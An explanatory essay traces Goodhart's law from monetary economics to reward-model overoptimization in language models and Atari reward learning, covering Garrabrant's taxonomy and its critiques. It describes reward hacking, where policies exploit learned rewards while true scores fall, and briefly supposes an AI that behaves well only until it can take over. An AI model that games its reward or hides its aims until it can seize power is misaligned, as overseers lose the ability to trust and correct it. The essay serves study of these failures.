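# From Goodhart taxonomies to measured scaling laws of reward-model overoptimization

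## Proxies, reward models and optimization pressure

Reward-model overoptimization can occur when engineers train a language model to score well on a learned measure of quality. The model's answers improve at first, then get worse even as the score keeps rising. Researchers treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, an observation from monetary economics that a measure stops tracking a goal once someone optimizes it.

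The true goal is what a system's designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it directly. A proxy is a measurable quantity that the designer optimizes instead. For example, a school might try to improve learning by raising exam results. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue that the importance of the failures that result from optimizing a proxy depends on how powerful the optimization is, which makes these failures especially critical for artificial intelligence.

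### Goodhart's law and its wordings

Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, made the remark that became Goodhart's law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. He claimed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The conference papers came out the next year, and *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* (1990) credits one of Goodhart's two contributions, "Problems of Monetary Management", with the first reference to the law.

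The regularities linked money to national income. In the early 1970s central banks began to use the growth of a monetary aggregate (a total such as cash plus bank deposits) as an intermediate target for controlling inflation. Each bank picked the aggregate that had shown the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that reads as Goodhart's own recollection, allows that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened them somewhat anyway. But the breakdown seemed worst in the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets.

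The same recollection describes the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without deeper theory, but offers two explanations in hindsight. First, people change their behavior to meet a target. This is the core of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. Second, the authorities who set the target want to report success, so they may adjust their own behavior or overlook manipulation by others.

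The best-known wording came two decades later. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities, tightened this to "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". McIntyre (2000) credits Strathern with a more succinct and more general restatement. Machine-learning researchers usually quote Strathern's version, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI do in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is closely related. It states that the more a society bases its decisions on a quantitative indicator, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor.

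These wordings are all qualitative, and they don't specify how much optimization pressure a measure can take before it fails, or whether performance on the goal then falls or merely stops rising.

### Training a reward model on comparisons

People need time to check whether an answer is helpful or a claim in it is accurate, and an optimization run can require scores for more answers than people could ever read. OpenAI describes the usual solution in a post on the mathematics of proxy objectives. The company trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict human preferences and uses the predictions as the proxy. The model whose answers it scores is called the policy.

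A reward model learns from preference comparisons, in which a person marks the better of two answers the policy generated for the same prompt. The reward model is usually a language model with a small alteration. Gao and colleagues, for example, take the architecture of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and add a "scalar head", a final layer that outputs a single number for the whole answer.

Nobody tells the reward model what that number should be. Training fits only the gaps between numbers. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a person prefers B is the logistic function of the gap:

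P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(B) − r(A))))

In an invented example, a reward model scores three answers to a factual question. Answer A is evasive and scores 0. Answer B is short and correct and scores 1. Answer C is long and confident but contains a serious mistake, and it scores 2. The gap between B and A is 1, so the reward model predicts that a person would choose B over A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. For C over A, the gap is 2 and the probability is about 88%. Equal scores would give 50%.

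The training loss for one comparison, called the logistic loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the answer the person chose. If the person picks B over A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person picks A, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, and a less expected choice produces a larger adjustment. Here, a choice of A narrows the gap 2.7 times as strongly as a choice of B widens it. Over many labels, the gap settles where the predicted probability matches the share of people who prefer B.

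Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. Gao and colleagues therefore shift all their scores so that the policy averages zero before optimization begins. A positive score then means an improvement on the starting point.

The reward model in the example is wrong about C. Careful readers would rate C no higher than the evasive answer, but a model trained mostly on comparisons that long, detailed answers won may well score it highest. The training data may do little to correct this error. If the policy produces A half the time, B 40% of the time and C 10% of the time, only 8 in 100 random pairs compare B with C. What people prefer on reading an answer also differs from what the designer cares about. OpenAI acknowledges this gap in its post but, like most of the experimental work, treats human preference as the true goal.

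### Two ways of optimizing against the score

The simpler method is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights do not change. Each use requires more computation, because the policy must generate n answers for every one the user sees. The method also cannot produce an answer that the policy could never have generated on its own.

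Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an update to the weights raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers that of the others. The updated policy then answers the next batch. Gao and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and others introduced in 2017. Scores from a single batch are noisy, and a large update based on them can ruin the policy, so PPO discourages large updates. In its usual form, it computes the ratio of each token's probability after the update to its probability before, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives no further credit once this ratio has moved too far in the direction the score favors, often beyond 1.2 or below 0.8. For example, if a token with a probability of 0.10 led to a good score, raising its probability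 above 0.12 earns no further credit.

This restraint applies between one batch and the next. It slows the policy's drift from where training started but does not limit the total drift, which can become large over thousands of updates.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Best-of-n has a natural dial, the number n, and reinforcement learning has another, the number of training steps. To put both on one axis, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy π and the initial policy π₀:

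KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

For each possible answer y, take the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The sum is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. It is zero if the policy has not changed and positive otherwise.

Best-of-2 on the three answers above shows the calculation. The initial probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The evasive answer A survives only if both draws are A, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. C wins unless both draws miss it, so its probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. B gets the remaining 0.56. The divergence is

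0.25 · ln(0.25/0.5) + 0.56 · ln(0.56/0.4) + 0.19 · ln(0.19/0.1) = −0.173 + 0.188 + 0.122 ≈ 0.14 nats.

OpenAI gives another example that helps show the scale of the divergence. If we keep drawing answers until one falls in a chosen subset, the divergence is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a single draw lands there. Requiring C, which turns up one time in ten, gives a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Ten nats corresponds to requiring something that turns up about once in 22,000 draws.

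For best-of-n with a continuous range of scores, a short formula that depends only on n gives the divergence. Gao and colleagues plot their results against d, the square root of this divergence. In reinforcement learning, designers often reduce the reward by a multiple of the divergence to keep the policy close to where it started.

The divergence measures any change in the policy, useful or not. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without altering the proxy or true score, while a very small, well-targeted change can alter behavior a great deal. They therefore trust the divergence for comparing runs of the same optimization method but warn against using it to compare different methods.

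### The rise, the peak and the fall

Suppose the true values of answers A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0, while their proxy scores remain 0, 1 and 2. Raising n then gives the following averages.

| n | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | KL (nats) | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
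| 3 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 1.28 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.57 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.57 | 1.81 | 0.19 |

The proxy score rises in every row. The true value peaks at n = 3 and then falls, and by n = 16 it is less than half its value without optimization. Early on, most of the gain comes from removing the evasive answer, A, on which the reward model and the true goal agree. Once A is almost gone, the proxy score can rise only if C replaces B, which lowers the true value.

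Experiments with real language models show the same broad shape at much larger divergences. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the true reward first rises and then falls as optimization against the proxy continues. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarization, it could typically reach a divergence of around 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall, and that best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to reach the same divergence.

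Strictly, overoptimization is optimization beyond the point where the true score peaks. The gap between the proxy score and the true score starts to widen earlier, while both are still rising, and the proxy score alone doesn't reveal when the peak has passed. Finding the peak requires measuring the true goal separately, at many levels of optimization and precisely enough to detect a modest decline.

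### From 2017 to 2022

The theory came before the measurements. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit, proposed in the post *Goodhart Taxonomy* that at least four mechanisms make a proxy fail under optimization: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The EA Forum dates the post to 30 December 2017. David Manheim then helped turn it into a paper with more detail on each mechanism, which MIRI's *New paper* (2018) announced on 27 March. Neither the post nor the paper set out to measure the effect in a trained system.

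Gao, Schulman and Hilton published their paper on 19 October 2022, nearly five years after Garrabrant's post. They replaced the human judges with a large, fixed "gold" reward model, defined its scores as the true reward, and fitted formulas for that reward as a function of d. They wrote that researchers had often seen the effect but had not measured it carefully because human preference data cost too much. This leaves open whether the measurement had to wait for large reward models and cheap artificial labels, or whether someone could have made it years earlier in a setting where the true reward was already known.

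## Four ways a proxy fails: the taxonomy of 2017–2018

Garrabrant's post *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, which other writers were linking to by October 2017, covers three mechanisms: regression to the mean, correlations that disappear at extreme values, and adversaries. In *Goodhart Taxonomy* that December, he renamed these regressional, extremal and adversarial, and added a fourth, causal.

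"Goodhart's curse" is a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment writer and co-founder of MIRI, for the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse, a result in decision analysis about choosing among uncertain estimates. According to *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on the alignment explainer site Arbital, an agent that optimizes a proxy hard will end up where the proxy overstates the goal, even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat. Nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for this, according to the entry.

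Manheim and Garrabrant call the optimizing agent a regulator. In their basic setup, the regulator cannot observe the goal, so it sets a threshold on the proxy and allows only system states that clear it. Regressional and extremal failures can arise from this selection alone. Causal failures require the regulator to intervene in the system, and adversarial failures require a second agent with its own goals.

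### Regressional Goodhart

Let G be the true goal, M the proxy and X some noise, with

M = G + X

An option with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also has a high X by chance. Selecting on M therefore selects for both, and the selected option's proxy value overstates its true value.

For normal variables the size of the overstatement has an exact formula. Measure everything from its average, let G have variance σ²(G) and X have variance σ²(X), and assume that the noise is independent of the goal. Now split the goal into a part proportional to the proxy and a remainder R:

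G = bM + R

Choose b so that R and M are uncorrelated. This requires b to equal the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. The covariance is σ²(G), because the noise contributes nothing to it, and the variance of M is σ²(G) + σ²(X). When two jointly normal variables are uncorrelated they are also independent, so knowing M reveals nothing about R, which averages zero. The expected goal at a proxy value m is then

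E[G | M = m] = m · σ²(G) / (σ²(G) + σ²(X))

If the goal has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, the goal accounts for 1/1.5, or two thirds, of the proxy's variance. An option whose proxy value is 3 above the mean is therefore expected to have a goal value 2 above the mean, with noise making up the other 1.

Garrabrant also describes the loss in terms of percentiles. In this example, about one option in 140 has a proxy value of 3 or more. If the regulator could rank options by the goal, the option at the same percentile would have a goal value of 2.45. Using the proxy instead loses the regulator 0.45 in goal value.

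The expected value of the goal still rises by two thirds of a unit for every unit of proxy, however far the selection goes. Garrabrant therefore calls regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of the four kinds. He also calls it the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy and the goal differ at all. He advises the regulator to keep choosing the option with the highest proxy value and, where possible, to find a proxy that correlates more closely with the goal.

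A commenter on the post, Unnamed, illustrated this with basketball. Height correlates with basketball ability, but the best player in the world at the time, judging by the NBA's Most Valuable Player award, was only 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 m) tall. A random seven-footer in his twenties would probably be pretty good at basketball but not good enough for the NBA. Garrabrant added a version of the example to the post.

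The regulator may also want to know how good the chosen option is. If the relationship between proxy and goal is known, the formula above gives the answer. Otherwise, Garrabrant suggests optimizing one proxy and estimating the true value with a second, whose errors are independent of the first's. Suppose the second proxy is M₂ = G + X₂, where X₂ averages zero and is independent of X. If the regulator picks an option with M = 3, the option's expected goal value is 2. Selecting on M does not inflate X₂, so the expected reading of M₂ is also 2. Machine-learning researchers do the same when they set aside data for testing, and some later did it with a second reward model. The estimate remains unbiased only if M₂ is not also used to select options.

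Garrabrant's advice to take the highest proxy value assumes the noise is equally large for every option. He lists the optimizer's curse as an example of regressional Goodhart, but Arbital illustrates that curse with a case in which his advice fails. Five actions are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are worth −$20 each, with a standard deviation of $100. About nine times in ten, the highest estimate belongs to one of the bad actions. Always taking the highest estimate yields about −$17 on average, while picking at random yields −$5. A regulator who knew how noisy each estimate was could discount the noisier ones, but a search over many options would then tend to pick those whose discounts were wrong.

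### Extremal Goodhart

In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives a simple example in which the proxy is a whole number from 0 to 1,000 and the goal equals the proxy, except at 1,000, where the goal is 0. The two are almost perfectly correlated because they differ at only one of 1,001 points. But a regulator who searches hard enough to find the proxy's maximum gets a goal value of 0.

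Garrabrant's more realistic example starts with a goal and a proxy that follow a correlated normal distribution, then discards every point outside a large circle. The circle represents a limit on what is possible, and there is no reason to expect that limit to follow the correlation. He gives no numbers, so suppose that both variables have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.8 and the circle has a radius of 4. About three points in 1,000 lie outside the circle. At a given proxy value m, the goal averages 0.8m if the circle leaves enough room above and below, and less if it cuts off the higher goal values.

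| Proxy value | Share of points at or above it | Average goal, no boundary | Average goal, with boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 in 6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 1 in 47 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 2.9 | 1 in 1,200 | 2.32 | 2.08 |
| 3.5 | 1 in 210,000 | 2.80 | 1.67 |
| 3.8 | 1 in 70 million | 3.04 | 1.08 |
| 4.0 | none (the limit) | 3.20 | 0 |

Up to a proxy value of 2, the boundary makes no visible difference. The average goal peaks when the proxy is around 2.9, roughly what the best of a thousand points would score, and then declines. At the right edge of the circle, the proxy is 4 and the goal can only be 0. Without the boundary, the same amount of selection would have produced only the mild regressional shortfall.

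The basketball example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m). A pituitary disorder caused his growth, he needed leg braces to walk, and he died at 22. A line fitted to the heights and abilities of ordinary players would predict that he was a phenomenal center.

Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes of extremal failure. In model insufficiency, one relationship between proxy and goal holds everywhere, but the regulator has learned a simplified version of it that is accurate only near the data. Suppose the goal is x − 0.02x² and all observations have x between 0 and 5. The squared term never exceeds 0.5 there, so the regulator might reasonably drop it and use x as the proxy. But the goal peaks at 12.5 when x = 25 and falls back to zero at x = 50. More data or a richer model could fix this kind of error.

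In a change of regime, the relationship itself differs between regions, so a regulator can learn it perfectly in the observed region and still fail. The paper's formula sets the goal to M + x up to some proxy value a and to M + y beyond it. If y is smaller than x, the goal drops once at a and then resumes its climb, so this model alone does not produce a lasting decline. In the paper's examples, an instrument may read wind speed too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for, and the relation between height and wind speed changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere.

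Garrabrant suggests two mitigations, quantilization and regularization. A quantilizer picks at random from some top fraction of the options instead of taking the very best one. In the circle example, picking at random from the top 1 in 1,200 points gives an average goal value of about 2.0, no matter how many points the search covers. Regularization penalizes extreme solutions, as the KL divergence penalty does in reinforcement learning. Garrabrant's general rule is to choose a proxy value that is high, but not so high that it leads somewhere drastically different from where the regulator learned the proxy. Following this rule requires some idea of where that boundary lies, since a quantilizer set to the top 1 in 70 million would do worse than one set to the top 1 in 47.

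### Causal Goodhart

If a proxy correlates with a goal but doesn't cause it, raising the proxy directly may not change the goal. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of someone who wants to be taller, notices that tall people are better at basketball, and takes up basketball. Height is the goal and skill is the proxy. The two correlate because height improves skill, but practice improves skill without increasing height.

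Garrabrant distinguishes causal Goodhart from the other kinds by testing whether the problem disappears when the regulator only looks for cases where the proxy is already high. Scouting skilled basketball players, for example, does turn up tall people. His first mitigation is therefore to choose among existing options by their proxy values without trying to change those values. A programmer who picks the algorithm that did best on some test inputs has not changed any algorithm's performance. A reader pointed out that the best of many algorithms probably scored well partly by luck, which is regressional Goodhart. When a regulator has to intervene, Garrabrant recommends first using statistical methods to check that the proxy causes the goal. He thought people mostly avoid naive versions of this error, and he could not think of a good AI example.

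Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places where an intervention can break the link:

- **Shared cause.** Some factor drives both proxy and goal, and the regulator sets it to a high value. Suppose two school tests both depend on general test-taking skill, with a variance of 1, plus independent errors with a variance of 0.5 each. The scores correlate at 0.67. If a teacher trains every student to the same high level of test-taking skill, only the errors still vary, and the correlation falls to zero. Scores on both tests may well have improved, but one test no longer indicates who will do well on the other.
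- **Intermediary.** The goal affects some factor, which affects the proxy, and the regulator changes the factor. For instance, fitness lowers a person's resting heart rate, and a watch converts heart rate into a fitness score. A drug that slows the heart raises the score and does nothing for fitness.
- **Metric manipulation.** The regulator changes the proxy itself, like a teacher who alters grades. One of Garrabrant's commenters imagined a college team in the early 1900s that gives all its players high-heeled shoes because tall players are better. The players become slower and injure their feet.

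According to the paper, causal Goodhart requires neither uncertainty nor any mistake about how the system works. A regulator might use a correct model of wind speeds to place windmills, but building many in one area would slow the wind enough to invalidate the model. Mistakes about causes can still do damage when the regulator only selects. For example, if it overlooks a factor between the proxy and the goal, that factor adds to the noise and makes regressional Goodhart worse.

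### Adversarial Goodhart

Garrabrant considers adversarial Goodhart the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. It involves an agent whose goal differs from the regulator's and competes with it for the same resources. Once the agent knows which proxy the regulator is optimizing, it gains by making high proxy values coincide with what it wants. In *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an employer rewards programmers for lines of code, and an employee who would rather do nothing all day writes a script that produces thousands of useless lines. The agent only has to corrupt the few cases with the highest proxy values, because selection will discard the rest.

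In Unnamed's basketball version, a college player grows his hair up so that NBA teams will measure him as taller. Garrabrant's post also gives an example about advanced AI, in which a system behaves well only until it has the power to take over. The proxy is good behavior in training, and the goal is good behavior forever. The system has its own aim, which is compatible with the proxy but not with the goal.

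Manheim and Garrabrant divide these cases by whether the regulator offers an incentive. When there is no incentive, they call the case adversarial misalignment. Their model still treats the regulator's proxy as the goal plus noise, M = G + X, and gives the agent its own goal, A. The agent acts first and keeps only states where the product A · X is high.

This is easiest to see when A and X can each be only +1 or −1 and all four combinations are equally common. High noise (X = +1) is then as likely to come with a bad outcome for the agent (A = −1) as with a good one. The agent keeps only the two combinations in which A and X have the same sign, so that their product is +1. The regulator then selects for a high proxy value, which favors positive noise, and every remaining state with positive noise also has A = +1, the outcome the agent wants. The paper's claim that A and the product are uncorrelated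 before the regulator acts is true in this example, but in general it requires noise that averages zero.

When the regulator does offer an incentive, the paper uses the term cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. The reward adds the regulator's proxy to the agent's existing goals. In a normal cobra effect, the agent then changes a cause of the proxy that the regulator had ignored or assumed to be constant, such as the number of captive snakes. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects, as a surgeon whose pay depends on survival rates might do by turning away the sickest patients.

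Garrabrant had few mitigations to offer. Keeping the proxy secret may work against people, such as employees who don't know how their manager evaluates them, but he did not expect it to work against a superintelligent adversary. He also suggested choosing a very simple proxy and optimizing it so hard that adversaries have no room to add anything. For example, someone who wants to go to Mars could ask for the fastest possible route, since a plan with hidden extras would be slower and therefore rejected. He wrote that this technique "is just all I have" and warned that extremal Goodhart would probably still make the chosen plan lethal.

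### Objections to the classification

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a later critique, argues that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law. If seven-foot players are better on average than shorter ones, then height was an imperfect measure of ability before anyone selected on it and is no worse afterwards, so no regularity has collapsed. The critique would reserve the term for failures beyond the error that any imperfect measure produces.

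The normal example partly supports this. The expected goal is two thirds of the proxy at every level, so the slope stays the same however strong the selection. But the correlation falls from 0.82 across all options to about 0.39 among those with a proxy value of at least 3, because the proxy values there are close together while the noise is as large as ever. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, so regressional Goodhart qualifies if "relationship" means the correlation, but not if it means the slope. In a comment on another post, Garrabrant himself called the regressional effect just what one loses by using a proxy and was reluctant to count it under Goodhart's law.

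The same critique finds the adversarial category too broad and proposes subdivisions, such as rewards whose highest point is in the wrong place, rewards whose local incentives point the wrong way, and agents that corrupt the information the regulator receives. In one example of bad local incentives, an AI agent learning to cross a room faced many penalties and rewards that were hard to reach, so it learned to walk out of bounds and end the episode with a score of zero. The critique also notes that three of the categories have statistical definitions while the adversarial one depends on agents, which makes it hard to show that the four don't overlap or that they cover everything. Its author had come to accept this as probably unavoidable.

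Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had already described the adversarial kind as less clear than the others and in need of more work, and he pointed to his later paper on multi-agent systems. That paper concludes that every multi-agent failure is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, "adversarial" describes who causes a failure, while the other three terms describe how it happens.

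In the comments on Garrabrant's post, a reader asked whether extremal Goodhart was just a special case of regressional Goodhart. Garrabrant answered that it was not, although the two can never be fully separated because regressional Goodhart is always present. In his view, the circular boundary makes the difference, because with it optimization works against the regulator instead of only missing the best point.

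Another reader objected to Garrabrant's example of sugar, which people evolved to like when it was scarce and now eat too much of. The reader thought this was ordinary extrapolation beyond the data, and would have kept the term "Goodhart's law" for things like artificial sweeteners, which separate sweetness from calories. Garrabrant agreed that a mismatch between past data and present conditions isn't always Goodhart's law. He argued that it is when conditions differ because someone has optimized the proxy to a large value.

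People who tried to apply the four kinds also found it hard to tell them apart. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* applies them to agreement as a proxy for being right, and its author could not decide which kind covers the effect of power. The failure looks adversarial if others deliberately deceive a powerful person, but it feels regressional if people give way more often to someone who acts with high status.

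In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz replaces the four kinds with errors a regulator can make about a causal diagram. The regulator may be wrong about which variables affect which, the form of the effect, or the distribution of the random components. This typology removes the mixture of statistical and agent-based definitions. It also treats every Goodhart failure as a misunderstanding, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant say causal Goodhart does not require one. The disagreement is partly about words, because Mateusz counts a regulator as mistaken if it fails to foresee the effect of its own actions. A regulator that knew in advance how much its windmills would slow the wind would not be surprised by the result.

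### Predictions and gaps

For selection on a proxy, the taxonomy indicates whether the true goal rises or falls as selection gets stronger, and sometimes the shape of the curve. With normally distributed noise alone, the true goal keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy. With a boundary like Garrabrant's circle, it rises, peaks and then falls. Intervening on a proxy that doesn't cause the goal leaves the goal unchanged, or lowers it if there are side effects, as with the high heels. Adversarial failure has no typical curve, because the result depends on what the agent wants and how much it controls.

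Neither the post nor the paper offers a unit for optimization pressure. In the circle example, pressure is the number of points sampled, and in the paper's basic setup it is the height of a threshold. Neither explains how to convert these measures into steps of reinforcement learning, so the models cannot predict whether a given training run has passed its peak.

The taxonomy also lacks magnitudes. Anyone could have drawn the curve for the circle example in 2017, without a reward model or human labels, and it would have had the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues later measured. But its peak would have depended entirely on the chosen correlation and radius, and no data existed to set those values for a real proxy.

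The taxonomy also leaves the effect of proxy quality mostly open. In the regressional formula, a smaller noise variance brings the expected goal closer to the proxy, but the taxonomy does not cover how much the noise shrinks when a learned proxy gets more training data or a larger model. For extremal Goodhart, a better proxy may not help in the end, because the goal is zero at the edge of the circle whether the correlation is 0.8 or 0.99.

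El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the effect of optimizing a measure depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how common very large discrepancies are. The four kinds of failure leave this factor out. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm, and find that long tails favor harm.

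Rare, large errors can reverse the trend, as an invented example shows. The goal is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The proxy is exactly right for 999 options in 1,000 and 10 points too high for the other one, regardless of how good that option is. Taking the best of 100 options by proxy gives an average goal of about 2.3, but taking the best of 1,000 gives only about 1.4. The chance of including at least one overrated option has risen from 10% to 63%, and an overrated option almost always wins. The proxy is still the goal plus independent noise, so the failure counts as regressional, the kind Garrabrant considered benign.

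## Games and toy environments with a known true reward

The models behind the taxonomy needed data from a real case in which researchers could measure both the proxy and the true goal. Video games provide such cases because they keep a score. Researchers can train a policy on a learned proxy while hiding the score from it, then use the score to measure how well the policy did.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues did this with nine Atari games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They extended a method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

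### Learning a reward from clips and demonstrations

Training starts with three to nine recorded episodes per game from an expert game tester. The policy learns to imitate these demonstrations and then plays on its own. A program cuts the policy's play into 25-step clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and shows them in pairs to an annotator. The annotator marks one clip as better, calls the two equal, or rejects the pair as impossible to compare.

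The reward model is a small image network with at most a few hundred thousand weights. At each step, it takes in the last four screen frames and outputs one number. Its score for a clip is the sum of these numbers over the clip's 25 steps. The training loss and the formula for P, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers a clip, are the same as for language models.

To allow for careless annotators, Ibarz and colleagues assumed that one label in ten is random and replaced the predicted preference probability P with 0.9P + 0.05. If the reward model scores one clip 5 points above another, the plain formula gives a 99.3% chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring clip, and the adjusted formula gives 94.4%. A mistaken label on this pair then produces a loss of 2.9 instead of 5.0, so it distorts the reward model less.

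The demonstrations can also train the reward model. In some runs, the program paired each clip from the policy's first attempts with a clip from a demonstration and labeled the demonstration as better. This added 1,000 labels to the 500 that the annotator gave at the start.

In each round after that, the policy trains for 100,000 steps against the current reward model, the annotator labels some new pairs, and the reward model trains on all the labels so far. A full run has 500 rounds, or 50 million steps, and uses 6,800 labels from the annotator. Ibarz and colleagues also tried 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. They covered the on-screen score with a black patch to hide it from both networks.

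In most runs the annotator was a program that picked whichever clip had earned more points, so the game score both generated the labels and measured the outcome. Christiano and colleagues had already used synthetic labels of this kind in 2017, in Atari games and simulated robotics.

The labels still give the reward model much less information than the score contains. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label whether it loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100. In games where points are rare, most pairs are ties. The synthetic labels also depart slightly from the score because the researchers added a penalty for ending an episode in every game except Pong. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the penalty was too small. The policy gained more by staying underwater and shooting than it lost by never surfacing, and it scored about 500 points. A similar policy trained directly on the score reached 12,400.

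### Freezing the reward model

To test the quality of the learned rewards, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best full-schedule run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new policy against it from scratch. Although the reward model was fully trained from the first step, the new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the score assigned by the reward model rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

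The paper shows the size of the collapse only in charts. For comparison, runs with continuing updates and automatic labels averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye. The Private Eye average was higher than the 42,500 points scored by a policy trained on the true score. A reward model can therefore be good enough to guide one policy to a high score and still fail when a new policy optimizes it from scratch.

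An ordinary check of the reward model might not have revealed the problem. When Ibarz and colleagues plotted learned reward against game score, the reward models trained on synthetic labels generally matched the score well, including in Montezuma's Revenge, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps. However, these stretches came from the policy trained alongside the reward model, and a new policy could reach situations that this one rarely visited. The match was also looser over 25 steps, and they blame badly timed rewards for some of the loopholes.

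*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes a related error, confusing reward with value. The proxy gives some reward for reaching an instrumental goal, a state that is useful only because it leads to the real goal. In the paper's main example, even a small reward of this kind makes the policy with the highest average proxy reward stay at the instrumental goal.

The same arithmetic could trap a policy in a game. Ibarz and colleagues discount reward by 1% for each step of delay, so a reward of 1 on every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in total. Suppose the reward model in an invented game gives 2 per step for standing next to a treasure and 100 once for picking it up. Standing there forever is then worth 200, while picking up the treasure is worth at most 100 if no other reward follows.

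Rewarding an agent before it achieves the goal isn't always harmful. In the robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, policies trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward made learning easier because it gave positive values to any behavior that usually led to high reward.

Continuing to collect labels during training fixes most errors in the reward model that a policy can exploit. Once the policy starts to exploit one, the annotator sees clips of the behavior and marks them as worse, and the reward model learns to score them lower. Ibarz and colleagues saw some temporary drops in game score during such runs, especially when many labels were wrong, but they saw persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. Christiano and colleagues had earlier found something similar in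 Pong when they collected labels only at the start of training. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless volleys.

The frozen runs thus show a rise in the proxy score from a learned reward model and a fall in true reward, four years before Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern. But they lack most of the data needed for a general formula. The paper plots a single run for each of the three games against training steps, with no measure of how far the policy had moved. Every reward model had the same architecture, so the runs can't show the effect of reward-model size. The number of labels varied in the ordinary runs, but all the frozen reward models came from the 6,800-label schedule, so the experiment can't show whether more labels would have delayed the collapse.

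### Human labels compared with synthetic ones

Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors with no experience in reinforcement learning and told them to judge only what they could see in each clip. The runs with these contractors used demonstrations and either the full label schedule or half of it.

Human labels led to a higher game score than synthetic labels only in Beamrider. The two performed about equally in most games, but human labels did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, partly because the contractors mislabeled 5% to 10% of pairs. When the researchers added errors to synthetic labels at these rates, performance fell significantly in Montezuma's Revenge but little in most other games.

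The contractors' preferences also differed from the games' scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although death costs no points, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the reward model could favor a policy that deliberately dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

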